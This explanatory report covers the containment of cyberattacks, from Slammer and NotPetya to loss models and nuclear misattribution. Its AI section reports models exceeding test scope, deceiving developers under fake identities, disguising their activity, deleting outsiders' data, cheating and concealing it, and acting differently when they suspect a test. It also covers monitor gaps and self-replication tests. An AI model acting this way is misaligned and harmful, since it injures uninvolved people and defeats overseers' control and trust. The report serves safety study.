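NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine in June 2017, reached at least 65 countries and caused about $10 billion in damage. Of the cyberattacks since 2008 that spread to many victims, none cost more, but the worst hurricanes have cost more than ten times as much. Past attacks are therefore good evidence that a state can lose control of a cyberattack, but much weaker evidence that this could cause a catastrophe.

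The table compares NotPetya with three other attacks and one accident. The costs are not adjusted for inflation and come from Johansmeyer (2026). *Rewriting History* collects published estimates for 24 events since 1998. Each of those events hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Stuxnet is not on that list.

| Event | Aim | Reach | Estimated cost | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
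| Slammer, January 2003 | Unknown | At least 75,000 machines | $1 billion | It ran out of machines to infect |
| Stuxnet, found June 2010 | Wreck Iranian centrifuges | Over 100,000 computers | Not on the list | Clean-up, patches and a built-in stop date |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Ransom | 150 countries | $4 billion | A researcher triggered a switch in its code |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Disrupt Ukraine | At least 65 countries | $10 billion | Victims disconnected and rebuilt their networks |
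| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | None (accident) | 8.5 million computers | $1.7 billion | The company withdrew the update, and customers repaired their machines |

### Slammer and Stuxnet

Slammer was a worm that infected computers running Microsoft database software. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It carried no destructive code, but it generated so much traffic that airlines cancelled flights and cash machines failed. Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier. Nobody has identified the worm's author, so it is impossible to know whether it spread further than intended.

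Many network operators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. According to Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, this cleared congested networks but did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every vulnerable machine. Blocking was unusually easy because the traffic was simple to recognise and little else looked like it. If the worm had used a more common internet service, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm itself.

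Stuxnet had a much narrower purpose. It was built to sabotage only equipment like that at Natanz, so it did little harm to most of the computers it infected. MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011) reports that the security company Symantec traced 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran. By the end of September 2010, the worm was on more than 100,000 computers, about 40,000 of them outside Iran.

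Stuxnet's creators also programmed it to stop spreading and delete itself on 24 June 2012, according to *The Story Behind The Stuxnet Virus* (Schneier, 2010). The stop date suggests that they expected copies to outlive the operation and wanted to limit the consequences. But it was a weak way to recall the worm, because it came two years after researchers had found it.

The damage Stuxnet did at Natanz is less certain than how far it spread. Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* finds the timing consistent with an Iranian official's account of when the attack happened. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) puts the plant's total at 9,000, which would make the loss about a ninth. Craig and Valeriano report a fifth, which may count only the centrifuges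 that were running. Iran continued to stockpile enriched uranium despite the loss.

Like Slayton, the political scientist Jon Lindsay took Stuxnet as a sign that cyberattacks are harder to carry out than people generally assume. That applies less to an attacker who doesn't mind damaging systems other than the target.

### A leaked exploit

WannaCry and NotPetya both used an exploit called EternalBlue. News reports citing former officials attribute it to the NSA, which has never publicly confirmed this. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit online on 14 April 2017. WannaCry appeared four weeks after the leak, and NotPetya less than eleven weeks after it. The American and British governments blame North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya, so two of America's adversaries apparently reused an American tool.

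Microsoft had released a patch a month before the leak, reportedly because the NSA had warned the company. Organisations therefore had about two months to install it before WannaCry, but many had not, including hospitals in allied countries. The agency's late warning helped only those that patched quickly.

Hacking tools can also spread without a leak, because a target may copy the ones used against it. In 2019 Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of other NSA-linked tools since 2016, at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have copied the tools after seeing them in an attack.

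WannaCry locked files and demanded $300 to release them. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* reports that it spread across 150 countries, delayed trains and forced British hospitals to cancel operations. The National Health Service later estimated that it had lost more than 19,000 appointments. Eling cites a cost of $8 billion, twice Johansmeyer's figure, but little has been published about how either estimate was calculated.

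Marcus Hutchins, a young British security researcher, halted most of WannaCry's spread on the day it appeared, largely by luck. He was studying the code when he triggered a switch without knowing it would have this effect.

NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their files. Johansmeyer, in *Surprising stats*, attributes it to Russia's GRU, yet even Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, reported an attack. NotPetya had no kill switch, so Russia could not have called it off to protect its own companies.

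The Danish shipping company Maersk had to rebuild almost its whole network. Its chairman said in 2018 that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported that Maersk could restore one essential set of records only because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected a computer holding a copy.

The usual estimate of NotPetya's cost, $10 billion, comes from the White House. Researchers at RAND gave a range of $3 billion to $57 billion, which Johansmeyer considers too wide to be useful. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS2020 Xtreme* (2020) attributes nearly 20 per cent of the losses from 103 extreme cyber events to NotPetya. Johansmeyer thinks NotPetya looks worse than it was because it is recent. After adjusting for inflation, he ranks it only tenth among the 24 events he compares, though many of his figures for older events are less reliable.

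### A faulty update

The American company CrowdStrike sells security software that has deep access to its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1 per cent of the world's total by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines grounded flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it but did not restart those that had crashed. Technicians had to fix many of them by hand.

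The specialist firms Cyence and Parametrix estimated the cost at $1.7 billion and $5.4 billion respectively. Johansmeyer chose the lower figure because the higher one was hard to reconcile with what insurers expected to pay. According to Skinner (2026), in *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*, American officials have found no evidence that an attack caused a string of outages in November 2026.

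After the accident, CrowdStrike knew what it had done and told its customers how to repair their machines. An attacker who sent malicious code through a similar supplier would not help victims recover, and might also wipe their data.

### When an outbreak dies out

Under a general rule from epidemiology, an outbreak dies out if each infected person or computer infects fewer than one other, on average, before being isolated. That average is the rate at which each one infects others multiplied by the time until isolation.

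Suppose an infected system reaches two others a day. If defenders take three days to isolate it, it infects six more. Those six infect 36, and the fifth round of infections alone adds 7,776 systems. If defenders isolate each system in under half a day, it infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak shrinks with every round.

Patching helps in the same way, because attempts to infect patched machines fail. If each infected machine would otherwise infect six others, defenders can contain the outbreak by patching more than five-sixths of machines beforehand. The faster they isolate infected machines, the fewer they need to have patched.

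| Time until isolation | Systems each one infects, at two a day | Share to patch beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 6 | More than 83% |
| 2 days | 4 | More than 75% |
| 1 day | 2 | More than 50% |
| 6 hours | 0.5 | None |

An outbreak that dies out can still infect many systems. If each infected system infects 0.5 others on average, one initial infection leads to two in total, counting itself. With an average of 0.9, the total is ten, so an attacker who started with 1,000 infected systems would end up with about 10,000.

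Moore and colleagues estimated that each machine infected by the Slammer worm initially infected about seven more a minute. To stop the spread, defenders would have had to isolate each infected machine in under nine seconds. If they had taken an hour, they would have needed to patch about 99.8 per cent of the machines that were still vulnerable. The researchers concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic, because no administrator can react in time.

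Infections spread less evenly in real networks than this arithmetic assumes. One computer at the centre of a company may infect thousands while most infect none, so isolating that computer early can matter more than the average speed. Disconnecting a hospital's systems may protect other hospitals, but it also cuts the hospital off from its own patients' records.

The condition also does not cover every disaster. Millions of computers crashed because they all received CrowdStrike's update from the company, not from one another, so isolating them would not have helped. The remedies for that kind of failure are to test updates, release them to a few customers first and avoid depending on one supplier.

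### How large could a single event be?

The best-known estimate comes from Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. They modelled an attack on a major payments system and estimated that it would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so the loss would be under 1 per cent of output over that period, but most of it would come early.

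The scenario in Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost* begins with malicious code in routine updates to software that financial companies use to confirm payments. The updates reach tens of thousands of networks. Customers then cannot pay for goods, banks cannot clear payments, and lending between banks stops. The scenario also includes lost productivity and a fall in consumer confidence, and projects a full recovery by the third year.

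The $3.5 trillion is an average of three versions of the attack, weighted by how likely each is. The mildest costs $2.2 trillion and the most extreme $16 trillion. Lloyd's gives the mildest a 3.32 per cent chance of happening within five years, and the most extreme 0.12 per cent. But it also calls the mildest a 1-in-30-year event, which would have about a 16 per cent chance of happening within five years, so it is unclear what period the probabilities cover.

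The attack would probably be very difficult. Lloyd's itself points out that most payments companies run their own software and keep different kinds of payment separate, so one flaw would not reach them all. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* notes that the scenario needs several unprecedented attacks to succeed at once. The worst case in the British government's risk register was an attack on a single financial network, and even that had only a "remote chance" of happening.

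In the Lloyd's model, the United States and China lose the most, at $1.1 trillion and $470 billion. Losses of that size should deter either government from launching such an attack deliberately, but they would not prevent an accident.

Eling, with Mauro Elvedi and Greg Falco, reaches much lower figures by applying the same economic model to six widely discussed scenarios. The model starts with the attacked industry's lost output, then traces the effects on dependent industries until each recovers. These are the estimated losses to the United States.

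| Scenario | Estimated US loss |
|---|---|
| Failure of a large cloud provider | $0.5–1.3 billion |
| Attack on telecommunications | $1.5 billion |
| Extortion of industrial operators | $11.6–34.8 billion |
| Attack on city services | $23.3 billion |
| Attack on several sectors at once | $24.2–47.1 billion |
| Attack on hospitals | $6.2–62.1 billion |

Even the largest estimate, $62.1 billion, is about 0.3 per cent of American GDP and half what Hurricane Katrina cost. But the losses depend heavily on how fast the victims recover. The hospital estimate varies tenfold for this reason, and the telecommunications estimate is low partly because the model assumes repairs take about a week. Recovery could take longer than assumed if an attack damaged equipment or kept reinfecting repaired systems.

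Lloyd's estimate of the loss to the United States is about 18 times Eling's largest figure. The estimates differ partly because Lloyd's scenario disrupts payments, which nearly every business depends on, and partly because the methods differ. Nobody can test either model against an event of that size.

Newer estimates come mostly from insurers, who worry about accumulation, where one event causes losses for many customers at once. *Ransomware still dominates, but systemic events are harder to model* (Araullo, 2025) reports a study by the reinsurer Munich Re and the analytics firm CyberCube. The experts they surveyed thought a major malware event could affect 25 per cent of the world's systems and fully compromise about 15 per cent. None thought it plausible that one would affect more than half. These figures are judgements, but 25 per cent is far more than the share of machines that CrowdStrike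 crashed.

Insurance Insider's *Global 1-in-200-year cyber industry loss could hit $46bn* reports that the broker Guy Carpenter modelled the insured loss from a once-in-200-years cyber event at up to $46 billion, 38 per cent above the previous year's estimate. According to Insurance Business' *Cyber's great contradiction*, modelling by Gallagher Re, Beazley and Munich Re suggests that a single malware event could cost insurers as much as they collect in cyber premiums worldwide in a year.

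Those figures leave out uninsured losses, which could be most of the damage. Insurers may also dispute claims. After NotPetya, the food company Mondelez fought its insurer for years over a $100 million claim before they settled, according to The Record.

Eling thinks private insurers could cover losses of the size he models. The reinsurer Swiss Re disagrees about the extreme cases, and argued in a September 2026 report with the London School of Economics that extreme accumulations of cyber losses exceed what private companies can bear. But according to Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, the report treats this as true "by definition". The claim is therefore a reason for governments to plan for such an event, but it is little help in judging how likely one is.

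### The case for doubt

Sceptics point out that people have predicted a cyber catastrophe for decades and it has not happened. Johansmeyer's chosen estimates for all 24 events add up to about $356 billion in 2025 dollars over 27 years. Natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024 alone. The costliest year for cyber events was 2003, at just over $130 billion, and 82 per cent of the total came before 2005. He concludes that societies can absorb such losses and should put more effort into recovering quickly.

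The data behind this are poor, as Johansmeyer admits. Many of the figures come from popular lists of the worst computer viruses. His two largest, for the SoBig and MyDoom worms, rely heavily on one consultancy, Mi2g, which other experts accused of spreading fear. If the early figures are too high, the true total is even lower, which supports his main argument. But the cost of attacks would also have fallen less than he thinks, or not at all.

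A more serious weakness is that 27 years is a short time to look for rare events. A disaster that happens once in 200 years on average would have had an 87 per cent chance of not happening in that period, so its absence is only weak evidence against a risk of that size. The data also end in 2024, before AI models could break into a defended practice network on their own.

Few deaths have been publicly linked to cyberattacks. A 2019 study of English hospitals found no rise in deaths during WannaCry. In 2025, King's College Hospital in London confirmed that a ransomware attack on a blood-testing company the year before had contributed to a patient's death. Researchers at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 elderly or disabled patients from 2016 to 2021. The true number of deaths is probably higher than the confirmed number,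 because it is hard to prove that a patient would have survived with faster treatment. It is still far smaller than the death toll of an ordinary war.

Wartime experience also supports the sceptics. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it launched cyberattacks on communications and energy networks, but Ukraine recovered quickly. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reviews this and other cases and finds that cyberattacks have helped armies only when the attacker was far stronger, and have never decided the outcome. Most of the effects were temporary and reversible.

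The security scholar Lennart Maschmeyer argues that speed, intensity and control trade off against one another in cyber operations, so gaining one usually means losing some of the others. An attacker who moves quickly has less time to study the target, so is less likely to cause serious damage or to know what else will break. Stuxnet damaged physical machines and stayed fairly well under control, but it took years of work. NotPetya did far more economic damage, but the attackers lost control of it.

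This is a strong argument against expecting cyberattacks to win wars. It is less reassuring about disasters, because an attack can cause one without the attacker controlling it. A government that cannot get the precise weapon it wants may give up, but if it is desperate, careless or badly informed, it may accept the loss of control and attack anyway. Bahrami and colleagues also argue that AI could ease the trade-off.

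## How could AI make a cyberattack harder to contain?

An AI agent could make a cyberattack harder to contain by continuing it in ways nobody ordered and by finding another way in when defenders block the first. Both have happened on a small scale. In July 2026, a model that AISI was testing left its exercise and tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. The attempt failed, and AISI found no sign that anyone was harmed. No agent is publicly known to have spread out of control from one network to another.

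### The July 2026 test

AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, which had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to see the most they could do. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers from a test system, and AISI stopped every run within an hour.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs.

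In the worst run, AISI's instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then found that a test machine contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and set out to plant malicious code there for the machine to download. The project it chose belonged to developers uninvolved in the test.

Mythos 5 submitted the code and emailed the developers while posing as a human. An outside programmer ran some of the code in an isolated environment and warned the developers that it was malicious. Mythos 5 then used a second fake identity to vouch for the change. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that the model called the problems an "honest mistake", appeared to fix them and tried to add the malicious code again. The developers never accepted the code. Mythos 5 was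 still pressing them when it reached the limit on how much text it could process in the run.

Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). The company had not seen a model manipulate real people this way in any earlier incident or internal test. It considered the overreach slightly less serious than in another Mythos 5 case, because the model had tried permitted methods first and had little chance of succeeding with them. It said the safeguards on Fable 5, its more widely available model, would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

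AISI accepts that its own choices helped cause the incident. It had given the model internet access, so the model did not break out of its test environment. Nobody had told the model to stay off the internet or avoid deceiving people. But the faulty instructions only partly explain what happened, because in some runs the model had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly and still targeted outsiders.

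### Attacking the wrong systems

An AI agent that attacks systems outside its task can spread harm even if its code never copies itself. Both AISI and Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's worst run many times, without real internet access, to find out why it had attacked such systems.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI restarted Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, indicating that the developer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25.

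When the researchers asked the model about the same situation in separate conversations, with about four clarifications, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) points out that the model did not answer these questions during the attack, so it had not necessarily acknowledged the harm in each run where it went ahead. The finding still matters for safety testing, because a model that gives the right answer about an attack in one conversation can carry out the attack in another.

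Anthropic's replays suggest that Mythos 5 was easier to turn away from an attack early in the run than once the attack was under way. Starting from early in the run, the model began the attack 83 per cent of the time, but only 13 per cent when Anthropic edited its earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when the record showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that the model gains "momentum". If so, an operator who wants to correct an agent with better information has to do it early, and may have to cut the agent off later.

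AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises to test whether other models behave this way. In each exercise, a model could attack an uninvolved outsider. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main stated reason for not trying.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
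| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring than it looks, because the model mostly held back when an attack seemed impractical. A more capable model with the same disposition might go ahead. GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of its runs the model reasoned that the results it was seeing were fake, so it might behave differently on a real network.

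Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to identify the situation as a possible test of their behaviour. Anthropic thinks better training may explain some of the improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they were being tested. The results also depend on the test used. In Anthropic's own simulation of an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30 per cent of the time.

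### Other incidents in 2026

As in the July test, agents attacked real systems in four other incidents that Anthropic has described. All four happened in hacking exercises built by one outside partner. The agents were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it on.

In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It then used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In another, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped once it identified them as real. When Anthropic replayed the run, the model usually continued. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

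Anthropic at first described these as closer to operational failures, because the models had reasoned that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation. It now thinks the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue. Mythos 5 stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that the internet was real.

Järviniemi and colleagues list further incidents involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Google said one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. Models also commonly break rules in milder ways during tests. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that all five models in an AISI study cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

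These incidents show that agents can attack the wrong target, but they are weaker evidence of how often a military agent would do so. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious as its four. In all four, somebody had asked the model to hack something and had removed its safeguards, so Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But a state's hacking agent would also have orders to attack and no filter against hacking, which makes these tests more relevant to an arms race than to ordinary use.

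### Adapting to a defence

A traditional worm fails against a patched machine, but an AI agent can look for another way in. Suppose each infected machine would infect six others if none had the patch, and defenders have patched 90 per cent of machines. Each infected machine then infects 0.6 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. If an agent can find another way into a fifth of the patched machines, the average rises to about 1.7 and the outbreak grows.

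This is only a calculation so far, because no known agent has spread that way. The observed cases involve agents that changed tactics against one target. When developers questioned its code in July, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic also describes a case outside testing in which a volunteer rejected an agent's code and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

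Agents also built on one another's work. In July, one posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. Shutting down one agent may therefore not undo its progress, and defenders also have to find what it left behind.

Adaptation is slow, however. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15 hours to get through AISI's hardest practice network, and the runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The Slammer worm infected most of its possible victims in ten minutes, too fast for anyone to stop it. A security team that notices an AI agent within a few hours has a chance to stop it, although an attacker can run many agents at once.

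Agents also make mistakes that expose them. Mythos 5 set off a security alert, sent suspicious code to strangers and kept arguing after they had caught it. It may have been conspicuous partly because nobody had told it to be discreet, so GPT-6 Astra's weak evasion score in Irregular's tests is better evidence that staying hidden is still hard for these models.

Defenders can use AI to respond as quickly as attackers act. According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, Hugging Face defended itself with GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. But it was people who stopped the July attack on the software project. AISI warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

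### Out of the operator's reach

An operator can call off an agent only if they notice that something is wrong and can still reach the agent. In the 2026 incidents, operators took much longer to notice the problem than to stop it. AISI took an hour to shut everything down, but the first unauthorised action had happened three days before the alert. Anthropic didn't discover the January incident involving Opus 4.6 until August. According to a Washington Post report listed in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI staff took weeks to notice what a group of models had done during a hacking test that spring.

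Automatic monitoring helps, but some kinds work better than others. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. Another kind, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the malicious package because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated.

An agent would be much harder to contain if it could copy itself to computers its operator did not control. RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI published in April 2025, measures the skills this would require, such as obtaining computing power and setting up a copy that keeps running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but in only 9 when AISI counted just the hardest versions. It struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies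 running. AISI concluded that models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

By the end of 2025, AISI was reporting that AI models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent. Researchers at Fudan University in China reported in December 2024 that two open models had copied themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of trials, but they did so on the machine they were already running on, which avoids the hardest steps of self-replication.

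A model's success rate on separate tasks also overstates its chance of completing the whole job. If replication takes five steps and a model succeeds at each one 60 per cent of the time, it completes all five only about 8 per cent of the time, unless it can retry failed steps. But these results predate the 2026 models. Mythos 5 has since opened accounts on real websites under false identities, though in the malicious package case it failed to find the money to pay for a phone number.

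The best argument against runaway copies is that large models need expensive hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, about the size of some of the largest open ones, takes up roughly 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Holding it in memory would require 13 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, and copying it over a fast one-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than two hours. Few hacked office computers could run it, and the owner of a data centre would probably notice the lost capacity.

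An AI agent can run in one place and attack thousands of machines over the internet without copying its model to any of them. Containment then depends on who controls the computers that run the model. If an attacker rents the model from a company, the company can close the account. If the Chinese or Russian government launches the attack from its own data centre, that government can switch the model off, but an American victim cannot.

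Even the operator cannot intervene when an agent is inside a network with no outside connection, as the US Army plans for ECHOTRIBBLE. The same isolation would limit how far the agent could spread, and the equipment inside the network would limit the size of the model it could use.

### Stolen and published models

A leaked exploit becomes less useful as people install the patch, but a leaked AI model has no equivalent remedy because it can look for new flaws after defenders fix the old ones. Its original owner cannot recall the copies, and anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

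In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with selected researchers, someone posted the model's weights online. Meta had meant to share the model fairly widely, so the leak is weak evidence of how well companies guard their best models now. In 2024, researchers at RAND identified 38 ways to steal model weights, and judged that no company could yet stop the most capable states from stealing them if those states made it a priority. There is no confirmed public case of a state stealing the weights of a leading model.

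A state may not need to steal an AI model, now that models as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro are free to download. Criminals use published models too. Bot Mutiny cites a WIRED report in which CrowdStrike described four hacking groups that used Claude and DeepSeek's open models in attacks between May and August.

Publication also gives defenders the model. Over time, a leaked model should become less dangerous to organisations that keep up with newer models, but not to those with equipment they cannot patch.

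### Shared software

An attacker who corrupts widely used software once can reach everyone who relies on it, much as CrowdStrike's faulty update did by accident. Mythos 5 attempted this on a small scale in July, but it chose an obscure project whose releases had only a few downloads each.

A human operation had already tried the same approach on a more important target. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Accounts that appear to have been fake pressed the overworked volunteer who ran the project to accept more help, and Jia Tan eventually gained permission to publish releases. Two releases in early 2024 contained a hidden way into other people's computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it by chance before most Linux users had received the releases. He was investigating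 why logins had become about half a second slower.

That operation took more than two years, and who was behind it remains unknown. Mythos 5 invented its identities and began its pressure campaign within days, but its attempt was clumsy and failed. An agent that could keep up a deception for as long as Jia Tan did could target hundreds of projects at once. No test has shown that a model can do this for years, and maintainers who expect such attempts can demand better proof of contributors' identities.

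AI models are also becoming shared software. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that if essential institutions depend on the same models, those institutions may fail at the same time. In July the agent tried to plant hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools to follow. If thousands of companies used the same tool, an instruction that worked at one company might work at all of them. Failure on that scale remains a projection, since AISI found no evidence that the July attempt did any harm. Companies can reduce the risk by using different models and by requiring a person to approve changes that would be hard to undo.

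### Haste

Competition could make all of this worse. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that races create pressure to deploy systems before testing them adequately, which fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

There is good evidence that testing has fallen behind AI progress, but little evidence that rivalry between states is the reason. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a new 24-hour review before using it more widely inside the company, but the review did not reveal the model's most worrying behaviour. The institute does not blame competition. AISI, which has no product to sell, admits it was too slow to reconsider its policy on internet access as models improved. Rapid progress can overwhelm careful organisations even when they are not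 racing anyone, although competition is one reason progress is so fast.

States also have selfish reasons to test their agents, since an agent that attacks the wrong company can expose a spying operation or provoke a government the state wanted to leave alone. Stuxnet was programmed to stop spreading on a set date, which suggests that some states care about control, but NotPetya shows that not all of them do. Carelessness is harder to correct in a military programme because a hacking unit would probably keep its failures secret, whereas AISI and Anthropic published theirs for others to learn from.

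### Expectations for 2027

Experts disagree about the coming year, and some of their forecasts are out of date. In May 2025, Britain's NCSC judged that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. Mythos 5 broke into the security company with nobody guiding it, which comes close to contradicting that judgment, though it is debatable whether the attack counts as advanced.

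*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes Chinese spies stealing the weights of a leading American model in February 2027. By then, the fictional model might also be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. The scenario, including its dates, is an informed guess about how events could unfold.

The people who investigated the 2026 incidents are more cautious about dates. AISI thinks behaviour like that in the July test could become more common as models become more capable and easier to obtain. Järviniemi and colleagues expect this to happen unless developers fix the underlying problems. Anthropic has found less biased reasoning in its newer models but considers the science unsettled. It supports a coordinated and verifiable limit on the pace of AI development. Sienicki and Sienicki, who study far worse outcomes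 than a cyberattack, note that many proposed catastrophes depend on abilities no AI has yet demonstrated.

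## Could a cyber incident start a war between nuclear powers?

No known cyberattack has started a war, and in peacetime one probably would not. The danger is greater if an incident happens while two nuclear powers are close to fighting, or if it affects the systems that warn of a nuclear attack. A government might then wrongly blame a rival, mistake spying for preparation for a first strike, or let automated defences hit back before anyone has judged the situation. It might also attack a rival's AI projects to avoid falling behind.

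### Blaming the wrong country

In February 1998, intruders broke into American military computers while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq for obstructing weapons inspectors. Some of the traffic came through the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. By the end of the month, investigators had traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who was helping them.

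In a worse crisis, a mistake like this could lead to war. Suppose something important fails. Officials suspect the country they already fear, which has a motive and may well have been inside their networks before. They retaliate before investigators finish. The accused government knows it did nothing, so it takes the accusation as a pretext and prepares for a larger attack.

A third party can also encourage the mistake by planting false evidence. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained clues pointing to North Korea. Security researchers recognized the clues as false within weeks, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. In a crisis, leaders might have to decide how to respond before investigators can complete that work.

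AI agents could launch an attack that no government ordered. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which players acted as senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. If a Chinese or American military agent attacked the wrong target, its government could truthfully deny having ordered the attack, but the country attacked could not tell from the denial alone whether it was true.

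Uncertainty about who launched an attack also weakens deterrence, because a government that expects to get away with an attack has less reason to hold back. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) lists the loss of confident attribution as one of four ways that AI could make deterrence fail.

### The American outages of November 2026

On Friday 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded all flights in the United States for about four hours. An outage had already cut millions of people off from Microsoft's services that week, and more failures followed. The table draws on ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026).

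| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November | Air traffic communications | Work on old cables flooded the network with data |
| 16 November | Online services at several large banks | A "software bug" at JPMorgan Chase |
| 16 November | Apps used by United Airlines pilots | A "technology issue" |
| 17 November | Apple Pay, the App Store and iCloud, for some users | An internal update |
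| 17 November | Sign-in at the hotel company Marriott | A technical issue |
| 17 November | A classified NSA communications network, which slowed down | Routine maintenance |

The government took the possibility of a foreign attack seriously. President Trump heard about the grounding within 30 minutes, according to CBS News' *A timeline of Trump administration's response to FAA ground stop* (2026). The White House activated its Situation Room. Ma (2026) reports in *FAA telecom problems that triggered the ground stop were so alarming* that the Defense Department, the director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI joined a conference call because they feared another country was responsible.

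They had reasons to worry. Hackers had recently spoiled food by raising the temperature of freezers across Europe and at American military bases, and Iran had threatened to retaliate online for an American war against it. News outlets were also widely covering a suspected Chinese spy in Silicon Valley, according to ABC News' *Could everything be broken?* (2026).

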